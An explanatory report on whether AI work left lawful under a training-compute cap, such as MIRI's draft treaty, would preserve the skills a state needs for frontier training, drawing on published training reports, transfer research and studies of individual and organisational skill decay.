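# Whether AI work permitted under a compute cap keeps frontier training skills current

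## What a compute cap forbids and what it leaves lawful

A compute cap forbids AI training runs above a stated amount of computation. People who propose one usually want to slow or halt the development of the most capable general-purpose models. They limit computation because inspectors can measure it, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. A cap leaves much AI work lawful. Companies could still train small models, adapt the large ones they already have and run them for customers, and scientists could still use supercomputers. Some of that work closely resembles the forbidden training, so the people who do it may keep skills that a state would want if it later decided to violate the cap.

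### Training, serving and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, a pattern of calculations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model works through a huge body of text or other data and predicts what comes next. A program compares each prediction with the actual data and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips that must stay synchronized.

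Post-training is any later training of an existing model. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards the attempts that succeed. Inference serving is running the finished model, whose weights stay fixed once training ends, to answer users' requests. Frontier training means training a general-purpose model at or near the largest scale yet used.

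A training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Policy writers use the H100 as a unit of computing speed, so a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is as fast as 16 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

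Breakout time runs from a state's decision to abandon the agreement to the completion of the forbidden system. The other parties care just as much about the response window, the time they have to act effectively once a violation has started. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two rival countries. It derives one side of that window from the time the trailing country would need to catch up with a halted leader, minus the delay in putting a response into effect.

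### Where policy stands in December 2026

No binding international cap on training compute exists. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September, they agreed only to further dialogue and to discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The only concrete commitment Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described afterwards concerns human involvement in military decisions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a limit on training. The next meeting is due in mid-December.

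Support for slowing AI development has grown inside the industry. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said in September that development needs to slow, though competition, profit and Trump's opposition stand in the way. A slowdown need not cap the size of training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, and in its illustration that share falls from 66% to 20%. A company under that rule might still carry out very large runs, though fewer of them, and its staff would lose much less practice than under a cap on run size.

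### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. The numbers in the draft are the team's best guesses and negotiators could change them, but they are exact enough to show what a cap would permit.

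| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Lawful without approval or oversight |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Lawful with prior approval and monitoring, using whitelisted methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, unless a carve-out applies |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden, unless a carve-out applies |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the near-frontier models of 2025 to leave some room for better algorithms. The separate limit on post-training covers existing models. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and some of those have published weights, which no treaty could recall. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and limits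 it to 10^23 FLOP, so people could keep using these models but could not change them very much.

Most of the serious lawful training would happen in the middle band, under heavy conditions. Before a run starts, the developer has to hand over the training code, open the training data to supervised inspection and estimate the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing. The coalition's technical body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it has concerns. The body also agrees in advance on a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run.

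The whitelist covers nearly every choice a training team makes, including the model's architecture, how data is prepared, the rule for updating the weights and how a run is divided among chips. A team in the middle band could practise an approved recipe as long as both governments kept giving permission, but it could not try a new one. A separate article of the draft restricts research into better general-purpose training methods.

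A second limit requires any group of AI chips faster than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Chips count as one group if they share a location, are connected by fast links or work together on one job.

The hardware limit of 16 chips is based on the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that it reaches half of the chip's theoretical speed. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years, so an undeclared cluster could finish a small run in about a week but would be far too slow for a forbidden one. Under the same assumptions, the largest ordinary run that the draft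 allows would take about 390 H100s 30 days. The largest AI data centres hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s.

The technical body may also authorise carve-outs from the cap for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director judges safe, though either the United States or China can veto them. A carve-out can permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP. These exceptions may matter more for skills than the thresholds do, since a generous carve-out for medical models, for example, could keep a team running very large jobs for years while the general ban stayed in force.

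Inference serving stays lawful. Owners could keep their chips and go on running today's models, with inspectors, cameras and power measurements to confirm that nobody is secretly training. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips, which would hinder training more than serving because training, as of 2025, needed far more traffic between chips. That would make a lawful serving cluster less like a training cluster than the same machines are now.

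### Six kinds of permitted work

A cap on these lines would leave six kinds of work that might plausibly keep people in practice:

- Training small models, freely up to 10^22 FLOP and with approval up to 10^24.
- Post-training existing large models, up to 10^23 FLOP.
- Serving very large models to users. The FLOP thresholds do not apply here, because they count training only.
- Training scientific foundation models, which are large models that learn from data such as protein sequences, genomes or weather records. The draft encourages applied research in drug discovery, materials and climate, and a carve-out could lift a run of this kind above the cap.
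- Running scientific supercomputers. The draft lists every supercomputer as a cluster that its owner must declare, but it has no quarrel with the simulations themselves.
- Safety research, the study of how models behave and how to keep them doing what people intend. The draft restricts it only where it would also advance general capabilities or make cheating harder to detect.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

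Permitted work may keep engineers' skills current without keeping breakout time short, so the two claims need different evidence.

One question is whether the lawful work keeps people able to do frontier training. Someone may retain a skill, meaning they can still do what they could on the day the ban began, without being current, meaning able to do the job after methods and hardware have moved on. The group is also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, with a core that probably numbers in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, who headed Amazon's research lab for general AI, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. A permitted industry could employ a million engineers without helping those 150 keep their skills, though it could also employ all of them.

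The other claim is about the whole breakout project, in which skilled staff are one input. The state also needs chips, a building with enough power, training data and working code, and then it has to wait for the run to finish. Several of these can go ahead at once. Imagine a state that needs 12 months to build a data centre while its staff need six months to get back into form. If both start on the first day, perfectly practised staff would save it no time at all. Now suppose that the data centre is already standing. Those same six months become the whole delay before the run can begin, and practised staff would remove it. (The figures are invented, but the dependence on hardware is real.)

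How much retained skill matters depends heavily on what the agreement does with AI chips and data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months as the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, so a few months' delay from rusty engineering skills would matter little. Their own draft agreement instead keeps the chips running in declared facilities and lets production continue, though it allows for yearly limits on output to prevent stockpiling. A state that withdraws by the rules must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters in that time. A state that expelled the inspectors would still have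 its clusters, at least until other states sabotaged or bombed them, which the draft permits as a last resort. Under that kind of treaty, a lack of skill could much more easily be what holds a defector back.

Breakout can also get faster without anyone's skill changing. In Gan's worked example, the trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so after two years the same catch-up would take only 5.74 months, even though the capability gap hasn't changed. The model has no separate term for staff skill. It is illustrative and uses assumed inputs, and a treaty that held down chip production would make the catch-up time fall more slowly.

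Finally, AI models may be able to supply some of the necessary skill. Scher and colleagues concede that if existing models could do a substantial part of AI development themselves, limiting training would no longer be enough and governments would have to control the use of those models too. In August 2025, they thought that the models then available could not obviously do this. That judgement is more than a year old, and an agreement signed now would leave considerably stronger models running. A state whose engineers were out of practice could use those models for coding, data work and debugging, so its breakout time might lengthen by much less than the loss of human practice would suggest.

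## The skills frontier training needs and how to test whether other work exercises them

A frontier training run involves quite different jobs, and someone can be excellent at one and very bad at another. The companies with the strongest models publish few details of this work, so the best accounts come from developers who release their models openly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory.

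A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute at six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). The two largest models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and only the weights used count. By this rule, the DeepSeek run took about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The largest K2 run took about twice the cap, and the largest Olmo run took almost exactly the cap. The leading American companies probably do bigger runs than any of these, and they may face problems that nobody has published.

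### Nine jobs in a large run

The first step is preparing the data: gathering trillions of tokens, removing junk and duplicates, and deciding how much web text, code and mathematics to include. Small oversights show up later in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early jumps in the loss to faulty passages, such as a single token repeated from beginning to end. Each phase of the same run used 16 data files, and duplicates that survived the cleaning sat at about the same position in each file, so the loss dipped 16 times per phase.

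The team also has to choose an architecture and dozens of settings. One setting is the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights. The *K2-Horizon* engineers had planned on 67 million tokens, close to what DeepSeek had used for an earlier model. They tested a scaled-down version of that batch, and half of it, on three small models, trying nine learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) for each combination. The smaller batch cut the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text held back from training, two of the models improved by about 1% or less, and the other did slightly worse. The engineers made a judgement call on this rather noisy evidence and halved the batch for the big run.

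Teams experiment on small models because they can do very few full-size runs, so they have to predict which small-scale results will hold at full size. The K2 engineers fitted a rule in which the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of active weights, so a model with four times as many needs half the rate. Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate, because very small models guess on mathematics and coding questions and their scores don't show which data is better. Ettinger and colleagues got round this with a measure called bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A model can improve on this measure while still getting every question wrong.

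A very large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it. Each server in the K2 cluster holds eight chips joined by very fast links. For the 375-billion-weight model, the engineers cut each layer's calculations into eight slices and kept all eight inside one server, because the chips must exchange results within every layer and only the fast links can carry that traffic. Each server worked on different text and all of them pooled their updates, which requires less communication. The engineers did not need to slice the layers of the three smallest K2 models.

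Keeping the arithmetic stable is a separate skill. Chips round every number, and extreme values can build up until the loss suddenly spikes. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several hundred sub-networks called experts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that returning to an earlier saved copy of the model stopped the spikes only temporarily. The engineers noticed that spikes occurred together with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make those values worse. Two changes helped: choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the weights, and clipping certain values, in one case to between −10 and 10. The engineers say they do not fully understand why these changes work.

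Hardware faults interrupt any long run, and they become more frequent with more chips. The K2 engineers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, about every 250 steps (one step is one update of the weights). They wrote software that relaunches a failed job from the last valid checkpoint. Once such software works, much of the skill is in the code. *K2-Horizon* comes with published training code, though somebody still has to adapt it to a new cluster.

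Reinforcement learning has less theory behind it than pretraining, so teams rely more on trial and error. When the K2 engineers applied their mathematics recipe to a late version of their smallest model, its answers lost most of their variety, which researchers call entropy collapse. The engineers overcame this by alternating mathematics with coding. At the Allen Institute, the last reinforcement learning runs for the first 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about five days, and Ettinger and colleagues lost at least one of those days to instability.

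The team evaluates the model throughout training, and the results change what it does next. The K2 engineers trained five specialist versions of their largest model and merged them. In tests, the merged model struggled with unfamiliar formats in the software that runs AI agents, so the engineers added a final round of fine-tuning.

The last job is deciding when to stop a run or roll it back, which means resuming training from an earlier checkpoint. Near step 199,555 of the largest K2 run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the loss jumped again in almost the same place. Six of ten resumed attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six failed there. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past that point. More spikes followed soon after, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 worked.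 The engineers had deliberately let the monitoring software keep restarting the run like this, because repeated failure at one step is their signal that a person must decide how far back to go.

That decision can use a lot of compute. The deepest of the run's 40 rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP by the same rule of thumb, which is twice the compute of the largest run that the MIRI draft would allow without approval.

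The cause of a spike is often unclear too. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites an earlier finding that spikes did not recur when researchers replayed the same data from a different checkpoint, so bad data alone cannot explain them. The K2 episode is consistent with this, since the same stretch of training ran without trouble after a deeper rollback. But bad data did cause the early Mellum2 spikes. An engineer has to work out the cause of a spike while the cluster sits idle.

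### What psychology knows about transfer

Psychologists call it transfer when practice at one task improves performance at another. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking certain words on printed pages and tested them before and afterwards on slightly different words. After one subject spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, their time for a fixed amount of that work fell from 617 seconds to 431, and their errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, the same person became only 4% faster, and their errors rose from 15 to 50. Where improvement carried over, the two tasks often had something specific in common, such as looking for the letter *s*. The experiments were rough and had only a few subjects, and Thorndike and Woodworth warned against relying on individual records.

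They explained that practice on one task carries over to another to the extent that the two share identical elements, and this explanation has lasted. *Transfer*, a National Academies review chapter on training for performance, describes a cleaner test from 1989. The psychologists Singley and Anderson broke down the use of three text-editing programs into 107 rules, some of which applied to more than one program. The more of a second program's rules people already knew, the less time they needed to learn that program.

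The chapter also describes a skill that failed to transfer between tasks that look the same. People practised sums such as A + 2 = C for 12 sessions and became about ten times faster per counting step. When the experimenters switched to ten new letters, the participants slowed almost to their original speed. They had apparently memorised answers, and although the same counting method worked for the new letters, having practised it helped them very little.

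Studies have found little evidence of far transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on quite different ones. *Cognitive Training* combines earlier meta-analyses of programmes that aim to improve thinking in general, and it finds no far transfer in any type of programme studied. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches the same conclusion about general perceptual or cognitive training and performance in sport, relying partly on existing meta-analyses from psychology. These results are strong evidence against the idea that any demanding technical work will keep a frontier engineer's skills current, but they are much less informative about work that closely resembles frontier training.

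In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci argue that a century of research failed to settle whether far transfer occurs because researchers kept comparing unlike cases. They set out nine dimensions on which two situations can be near or far. Three concern what people learned, and six concern the setting, including the field of knowledge, the time elapsed, the purpose, and whether people work alone or in a group. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions and no tests of many important ones. On this view, a single figure for how well lawful AI work preserves frontier skill makes little sense, because the same work may be close to frontier training on one dimension and distant on another.

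According to the National Academies chapter, learners do not practise recognising when to use a procedure if exercises always make the choice obvious. The chapter also reports that people who learned to evaluate functions in the programming language LISP became better at evaluating other functions but not at writing them. By analogy, someone who reads training logs every day may still be unable to run the training.

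### A four-question test

Most of this research concerns individuals learning short tasks. None of it measures transfer between kinds of AI work, so applying it to a compute cap takes some judgement. The test below adapts the research for that purpose and assesses one job at a time. It is new, and nobody has validated it.

1. Is the task the same?
2. Are the scale and the coupling between machines the same? (Coupling is how far chips depend on one another's results to continue.)
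3. Do errors show themselves and cost something in the same way?
4. Do the same people do it often enough?

If the answer to the first question is no, the work does little for that job and the other three questions hardly matter. The answers to those three are matters of degree.

Smaller scale alone does not rule out useful practice. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied it to their 32-billion-weight model. The 7-billion-weight K2 model needed 43 rollbacks, slightly more than the largest K2 model, in a run of roughly 10^24 FLOP. The 32-billion-weight K2 model needed only 13, so the number of rollbacks evidently does not rise smoothly with model size. Coupling can change more abruptly, because once a job outgrows one server, its chips also depend on the slower network between servers.

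The third question is included because recognising a problem is part of the skill. Crashes are obvious, but *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a failure in mixture-of-experts training that is harder to notice, in which some experts in effect die while the statistics on where the router sends tokens still look healthy. Engineers who have met only obvious failures may not think to check for it. Cost also matters, because people who can restart for a few dollars never have to weigh a day's lost training against the chance that a fault will return.

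"Often enough" in the fourth question depends on how quickly a skill fades, which varies by job. "The same people" means the small group a state would call on for a breakout, though other engineers who do the work may become replacements.

The test has the same weakness as the theory of identical elements. The National Academies chapter says it is hard to know in advance which elements matter, and that some tasks with a lot in common show little transfer. A "yes" on the test is therefore a reasoned guess. Much better evidence would come from watching a team that had done only permitted work for two years attempt a larger, supervised run.

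### An example: fine-tuning a small model on eight chips

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights on a server with eight H100s. The MIRI draft allows this without a declaration because eight chips are below its limit of 16. Ettinger and colleagues trained their model of that size at 7,700 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, a billion tokens take about four and a half hours, and at their price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $72.

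| Job | Does the fine-tuning exercise it? |
|---|---|
| Preparing data | Partly. The engineer looks for the same junk and duplicates, but in a far smaller set |
| Choosing architecture and settings | Settings only. The architecture already exists |
| Predicting results from smaller runs | No. The real run is cheap enough to try |
| Splitting a model across chips | Slightly. Everything stays inside one server |
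| Keeping the arithmetic stable | Partly. The number formats are the same, but a short run gives few chances to see rare faults |
| Recovering from hardware faults | Hardly. The engineer can start again |
| Reinforcement learning | Only if the project includes it |
| Evaluation | Largely. Many of the benchmarks and much of the code are the same |
| Deciding when to stop or roll back | Hardly. A wrong decision costs a few hours |

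When other work exercises a skill only weakly, the reason is usually that its runs take little compute, so people can try several options instead of committing to one. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their 32-billion-weight model at four learning rates side by side and then compared the results. Someone with eight chips can do the same with a small model over a weekend. A team about to start a run of several months has to commit to one learning rate based on much smaller experiments, and fine-tuning gives no practice at doing that.

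This server allows some practice with coupling. The K2 engineers sliced their largest model within groups of eight chips in one server, and an engineer could rehearse that technique on this machine's eight chips. A model with 7 billion weights doesn't require it, though, so most people who fine-tune one would have no reason to use it. Work on a single server gives no practice with the network between servers.

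Fine-tuning does best on frequency, because one person can finish several runs a week and do every step alone. Someone who had worked on frontier runs before the ban would keep up the habits of checking data and reading evaluations, but would get no practice at prediction, large-scale splitting or rollbacks. Fine-tuning can't maintain frontier skills in a newcomer who has only worked on small models, because that person never acquired them.

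## How fast complex technical skills fade without practice

An engineer who spends a ban fine-tuning small models will slowly get worse at tasks that fine-tuning doesn't involve, such as deciding how far to roll back a large run. Nobody knows how quickly this would happen, and there is little direct evidence about AI engineers because no leading laboratory has stopped frontier training for several years and then restarted it. The closest evidence comes from aircraft factories, shipyards, ambulance crews, and experiments that taught people a task and retested them months later.

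### Retention and currency

An engineer might remember how to divide a model among the chips of 2026 but not be current, and struggle with later chips that are connected differently. Someone else might read every new paper and still be badly out of practice when a real training run goes wrong.

The problem a state would face depends on whether the agreement restricts research as well as training. The MIRI draft restricts both. If that worked, training methods would hardly change, and an engineer who came back after five years would find roughly the same job. The main difficulty would be retaining skills, though engineers would still have some catching up to do, because the draft lets chip production continue and someone has to adapt training code to new chips. If the agreement capped compute but allowed research, laboratories would keep inventing methods and trying them on small models, so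 a returning engineer would have to learn what had changed as well as recover the old skills.

A state may not need current skills. If it only wants to repeat a training run that was at the frontier when the ban began, and it has kept the chips and the code, the old methods will still work. Current skills matter more once new chips have replaced the old ones, or if the state wants to match a rival with better methods.

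### How individuals lose skills

In a typical experiment, psychologists train people on a task, then test them again after a period without practice. They express the loss as the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer down to about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

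The best-known meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) of skill decay is by Arthur and colleagues (1998). *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reprints its results and repeats the analysis on studies from the same period, including only tasks with a physical component.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all measures | Tatel's repeat, accuracy only |
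|---|---|---|
| A week or less | −1.01 | −0.13 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | −0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | −0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | −0.18 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | −1.12 |
| More than a year | −1.27 | −2.51 |

Neither column declines smoothly. Each row pools different studies of different tasks, and some rows have very few results. For gaps of more than a year, Arthur and colleagues had three results and Tatel had seven. For gaps of a week or less, Arthur and colleagues' older analysis found a large loss and Tatel found very little. Tatel attributes this difference to the older analysis including tasks that also depend on factual knowledge. Frontier training involves almost no physical skill and depends heavily on factual knowledge, so the older analysis's mix of tasks may be the better guide to it, and some loss may come early.

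Tatel's main analysis adds research published since 1998 and covers 1,352 results from 457 sources. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular practice. Speed fell by 0.06 a month, as did measures that combine speed and accuracy. The fitted line for accuracy shows a loss of 1.18 standard deviations after one year and 2.12 after two. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), also reports that people lose half of their training gains in about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for the combined measures.

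Results vary widely around these averages, and the length of the gap accounts for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results. Only 14 of the 493 gaps lasted more than a year, and Tatel excluded the two longest, of five and ten years, when fitting the line. Extending that line to ten years would give a meaningless loss of nearly ten standard deviations. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, pooled 111 results and found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

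How fast a skill fades also depends on the type of task. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory experiment, volunteers spent four to eight hours learning two tasks and returned up to 114 days later. Forgetting appeared to be negligible for continuous control, such as riding a bicycle, but considerable for procedures, such as operating a computer. An AI engineer's work is much closer to operating a computer, which suggests these skills would fade faster. But forgetting also depended on how much people had learned, and the volunteers had at most a day's practice, while a senior engineer may have years.

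Surgeons in training are a closer match, since they have already spent years in a demanding profession. Some leave the operating theatre for a research post and then return. In one study Tatel cites, these trainees and their supervisors felt that complex technical skills had slipped, but the study did not measure performance. In another, only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. These students were beginners, though, and may hardly have used the skills.

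Most of these tests measure performance on the first attempts after a gap. A team preparing a breakout would have weeks to rehearse while other people prepared the building and the data, so first-attempt scores probably overstate how much the gap would hinder the team. But rehearsal may not restore everything. Tatel cites research on tank crews in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore procedural knowledge to an adequate level.

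AI engineers probably forget commands, settings and the order of steps fastest, but a well-run laboratory has most of those in code and documents. Judgement about an ambiguous loss curve is harder to write down, and the experiments give no good estimate of how long it lasts in someone who has used it for years.

### How organisations lose skills

A company can lose a skill even if none of its staff forget anything, because people leave. Economists have tried to measure this from production records, starting with the learning curve, which describes how the work needed for each unit falls as a factory gains experience:

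hours for the next unit = A × E^θ

E is the stock of experience, A is a constant and θ is a negative number that sets how steeply the hours fall. In the traditional version, E is simply the number of units built so far. To allow for forgetting, economists shrink the stock every month and then add the latest output:

E this month = δ × E last month + units built last month

If δ is 1, the factory loses none of its stock of experience, and if δ is 0.9, it loses a tenth of that stock every month. The economist looks for the values of δ and θ that best fit the recorded hours. This works well only if output rises and falls, because under steady production, fast learning with some forgetting looks the same as slower learning with none.

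Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses data from Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. The data are unusually well suited to measuring forgetting because yearly output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft. The labour needed per aircraft had fallen to about a sixth of the first one's by the 112th, but then it rose again, which a pure learning curve cannot explain. Productivity also influences how many aircraft a company builds, so Benkard used outside factors such as the oil price and world economic output to separate cause from effect. Allowing for forgetting cut the model's squared error by more than three quarters. The estimate of δ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, was 0.96, so 61% of the experience held at the start of a year remained at the end.

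If a company with a stock of experience of 100 stops production completely, it has 100 × δ^t left after t months. The table shows the results for Benkard's rate and three others.

| Monthly loss | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% (illustrative) | 89 | 70 | 30 |
| 4% (Benkard) | 61 | 23 | 0.7 |
| 15% | 14 | 0.3 | 0 |

A smaller stock of experience does not reduce performance proportionally. With Benkard's estimate of −0.63 for θ, the next aircraft would need 36% more labour after one idle year and 2.5 times as much after three. After ten years the formula gives 22 times as much, because it sets no upper limit on labour. That cannot be right, since the first aircraft needed only about six times as much labour as the best one. A more sensible reading is that after ten years the company would have no useful experience left.

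Other estimates differ enormously. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. Their evidence included the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which draws on a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, gives their rate as 15% to 25% a month. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to records in the National Archives and controlled for changes in what the yards were building. The new rates were much smaller and, in Thompson's view, may well be zero. (The blog post attributes a rate of 3% to 6% a month to Thompson, which is hard to square with that.)

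Critics have also challenged Benkard's result. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes work by the economists Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival of Lockheed. At both companies, costs rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the strikes may have been too short to cause much forgetting. Lockheed's 1977 strike lasted three months, and by Benkard's own figures a complete stoppage of that length would raise the labour needed for the next aircraft by only about 8%.

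Their other argument is harder to answer. Their model, which includes parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft, closely reproduced the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without assuming any forgetting. For the L-1011 they had no data on parts shortages and used a stand-in, but forgetting again seemed less important. Benkard had tested for the effect of the strike and found almost none, but parts shortages remain a plausible alternative to forgetting.

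The stock of experience also reflects more than skill. Thompson's earlier *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) shows that estimates of learning in the same shipyards change when data on new equipment are included, and that the yards gained part of their speed by letting quality fall. Similarly, if an AI laboratory's runs became cheaper because it bought faster chips, an economist might wrongly attribute the savings to its engineers' learning.

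Staff turnover may matter more than fading memory. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) used records of trauma calls from 1991 to 2005 to follow individual paramedics at ambulance companies in Mississippi. This made it possible to separate the skill that paramedics lost while still employed from the experience that companies lost when people left. Turnover caused twice as much loss as skill fading. If the same ratio held at an AI laboratory, a lawful business that kept the old team together would prevent up to two thirds of the loss, even if its daily work gave them no relevant practice.

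Benkard's figure of 4% a month also partly reflects how aircraft makers employ people. Under their contract with the machinists' union, senior workers could move into other people's jobs when positions opened or during layoffs, and a single opening could lead to as many as ten moves. Workers learned the manual work by repetition. Benkard contrasts this with industries such as semiconductors, where engineers improve the process through constant small adjustments. Frontier training looks more like chipmaking in this respect, and code preserves many of the adjustments, which suggests slower forgetting. But Benkard also attributes some of the forgetting to tasks that workers repeated only occasionally, and even a leading laboratory does very few of its largest training runs in a year.

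An estimate of 4% a month seems high for a training team that stays together and keeps good records, but it could be too low for a company that breaks the team up.

### When the methods change as well

The L-1011 also provides a rare measurement of how well building one product keeps skills current for another. In 1978 Lockheed began building a version with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Workers built it in the same plants alongside the older versions, but Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience with those versions carried over to it. The first aircraft of the new type therefore needed about 25% more labour than another of the old type would have.

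Losses from forgetting and from outdated skills can compound. If a company stopped production for a year, forgot at Benkard's rate, and then started on the new version, it would have 43% of its useful experience (0.61 × 0.70) and would need about 1.7 times the labour, compared with 1.36 times for the same design. Benkard regards 70% as an upper limit on how much experience would transfer to a completely different aircraft. Nobody has a comparable figure for a new model architecture or a new generation of chips, and several such changes could occur during a long ban that left research unrestricted.

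David and Brachet point out that when technology changes, the experience of long-serving staff loses some of its value, so a company loses less when they leave. This implies that a research ban in an AI agreement would make experienced staff more valuable. A state could keep using their knowledge for years, but losing them would harm it more. Without a research ban, veterans and newcomers would both have to learn the new methods, and the veterans would have a smaller advantage.

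### Working through AI

Engineers can also lose practice without leaving the job. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so some coding skills may be fading before any ban begins.

The best-known warning comes from medicine. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* reports a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. These doctors had kept doing colonoscopies, so practice with AI apparently did not preserve their unaided skill. Lost skill may not explain the whole fall, because detection rates also depend on which patients come in and how busy the clinic is. Spotting growths is also a visual task in which a doctor has only seconds to notice something, whereas an engineer investigating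 a loss spike has longer to think but may have handed over much more of the work.

Whether supervising AI agents counts as practice depends on what the supervisor does. If an agent investigates a spike, suggests a cause and recommends rolling back 4,000 steps, an engineer who approves the plan has practised judging an explanation. That may do little to help the engineer find one, just as practice in evaluating LISP functions did little to help people write them. Supervision should help most with evaluation and with decisions about rollbacks, provided the engineer really makes those decisions. It probably does little for debugging or for writing the code that splits a model across chips.

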